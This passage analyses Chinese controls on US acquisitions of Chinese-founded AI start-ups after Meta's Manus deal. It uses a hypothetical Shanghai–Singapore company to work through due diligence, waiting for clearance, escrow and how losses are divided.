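Meta's purchase of Manus is still the only named American acquisition of a Chinese-founded AI company that the controls are known to have stopped. O'Melveny predicts a chilling effect on similar deals, with longer reviews and more orders issued after deals close. A lawyer quoted by Ang expects intense scrutiny of any Chinese-founded AI start-up that seeks an American buyer. These forecasts are reasonable, but they come from firms that sell advice on such deals. The lack of other examples is weak evidence against them, because a buyer that loses interest before making an offer leaves no public record.

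A fall in such purchases could also have other causes. Share listings produced nearly 90% of the value that venture investors in the Asia-Pacific region realised in the first half of 2026. Those listings were worth $81.9 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. A founder who can list in Hong Kong at a high price has less reason to sell to an American company. The US Treasury's proposed ban on investing in Chinese AI developers could also deter buyers.

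### A hypothetical purchase

Suppose three Chinese founders started an AI company in Shanghai in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The company sells an agent that prepares company accounts. Half of its 60 engineers work in Singapore and half work for a subsidiary in Shanghai. An American software company wants to buy the whole business for $1 billion.

#### What the buyer needs to find out

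The buyer should find out who wrote the core software, where they worked and which company owned the rights at the time. In this case the first three years of work took place in Shanghai, and half the work still happens there. Chinese regulators would have an easier case than they had with Manus because the buyer would indirectly acquire a working Chinese business, so they would not need to rely on where the technology came from.

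A buyer needs to know which engineers understand the most valuable parts of the product and whether it plans to move any of them. If the Shanghai team designed the planning software and that technology is on the export list, sending team members to California to teach American colleagues could breach the outbound regulations. A Chinese order would also be easier to enforce because the team is in Shanghai.

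**Data.** Suppose the founders first trained the agent on the accounts of 200 client businesses in Shanghai. The buyer would need to know whether those clients agreed to this use, whether copies of the data are now in Singapore and whether any of the data count as "important" under Chinese law.

The buyer should find out how the software moved to Singapore in 2025 and ask for any contract, the price paid and any government approval. The transfers continue, because the Shanghai team sends new code to Singapore every week. Shumaker's *China Made Meta Give Back a $2 Billion Artificial Intelligence Acquisition* also advises buyers to check whether the restructuring itself had Chinese approval.

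Buying a whole company gives the buyer control, but a smaller stake might too. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) proposes a checklist for Southeast Asian governments that is also useful to buyers. It covers whether founders or investors keep vetoes or informal influence, and whether staff remain subject to legal duties abroad.

The Shanghai office also creates a problem under US law. The buyer could not rely on the US exception for buying out all Chinese owners, because it would still own a Chinese subsidiary. So the buyer would have to check whether the agent falls within the Treasury's current AI categories.

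#### Asking before paying

The buyer can sign the contract but make completion depend on clearance from the NDRC's review office, or on its confirmation that no review is needed. The contract should stay open for at least seven months or so, because a full review can take that long. The parties may also need separate conditions for an export licence, data approvals and any outbound review of the founders' sale.

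A hypothetical example illustrates the value of waiting for clearance before paying. In it, the NDRC has a 30% chance of prohibiting the purchase. A buyer that had already paid could then resell the company for only $800 million and would lose the $50 million it spent combining the businesses. A buyer that waited would lose $20 million to the delay whatever the result, plus $10 million in fees if the purchase were prohibited. The example leaves out the sellers' own costs and the profits both sides hoped to make.

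| Arrangement | Buyer's loss if prohibited | Buyer's average loss | Sellers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close without asking | $250 million | $75 million | None |
| Close without asking, with $200 million of the price in escrow | $50 million | $15 million | $60 million |
| Wait for clearance | $30 million | $23 million | None |

In escrow, a third party would hold $200 million of the price and release it to the sellers only if no prohibition came by an agreed date. This protects the buyer, but the two sides together still lose $75 million on average, because escrow only shifts the loss from the buyer to the sellers. Waiting for clearance cuts the average combined loss to $23 million, since the buyer never has to give back a company it has paid for.

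A buyer might still close quietly if it thought the Chinese authorities would not notice. With these numbers, that would cost less than waiting only if the chance of a later prohibition were below about 9% ($23 million divided by $250 million). After Manus, few buyers could assume the chance was that low for a company with 30 engineers in Shanghai.

#### Dividing the losses

Shumaker recommends that sellers guarantee certain facts and compensate the buyer if they are false. The founders might guarantee, for example, that the 2025 transfer needed no export licence. But the NDRC could prohibit the purchase even if every guarantee were true, so the contract needs a separate clause for a prohibition where neither side is at fault.

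A promise to repay is also less useful than escrow, because venture funds normally pass sale proceeds on to their own investors. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had already received their money when the Manus order came, according to Capital Brief. The buyer could instead ask for a lower price. In this example, a $75 million discount would cover its average loss from closing without clearance, but not the full $250 million it would lose if China prohibited the deal.

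Sellers also need protection, since they cannot sell to anyone else during the seven-month wait for clearance and their engineers may leave because of the uncertainty. Sellers could ask the buyer to pay a fixed fee if the deal is not cleared.

Morgan Lewis suggests alternatives that may attract less scrutiny, such as licensing the technology or investing only in less sensitive parts of the business. Licensing would let the owners keep the company, but it might itself count as a technology export from Shanghai. The buyer could also acquire only the Singapore business and leave the Shanghai team with Chinese owners, much as MiroMind separated its operations. The buyer would then lose half the engineers and still own software they had helped to write.

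Clearance and escrow can greatly reduce the buyer's financial risk if China reverses a deal. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies whom Shumaker quotes, therefore goes too far in saying that no clever structure can price out the risk of reversal. His claim is closer to the truth for founders, who could be unable to leave China during an investigation, as Xiao was, whatever the contract's financial terms.
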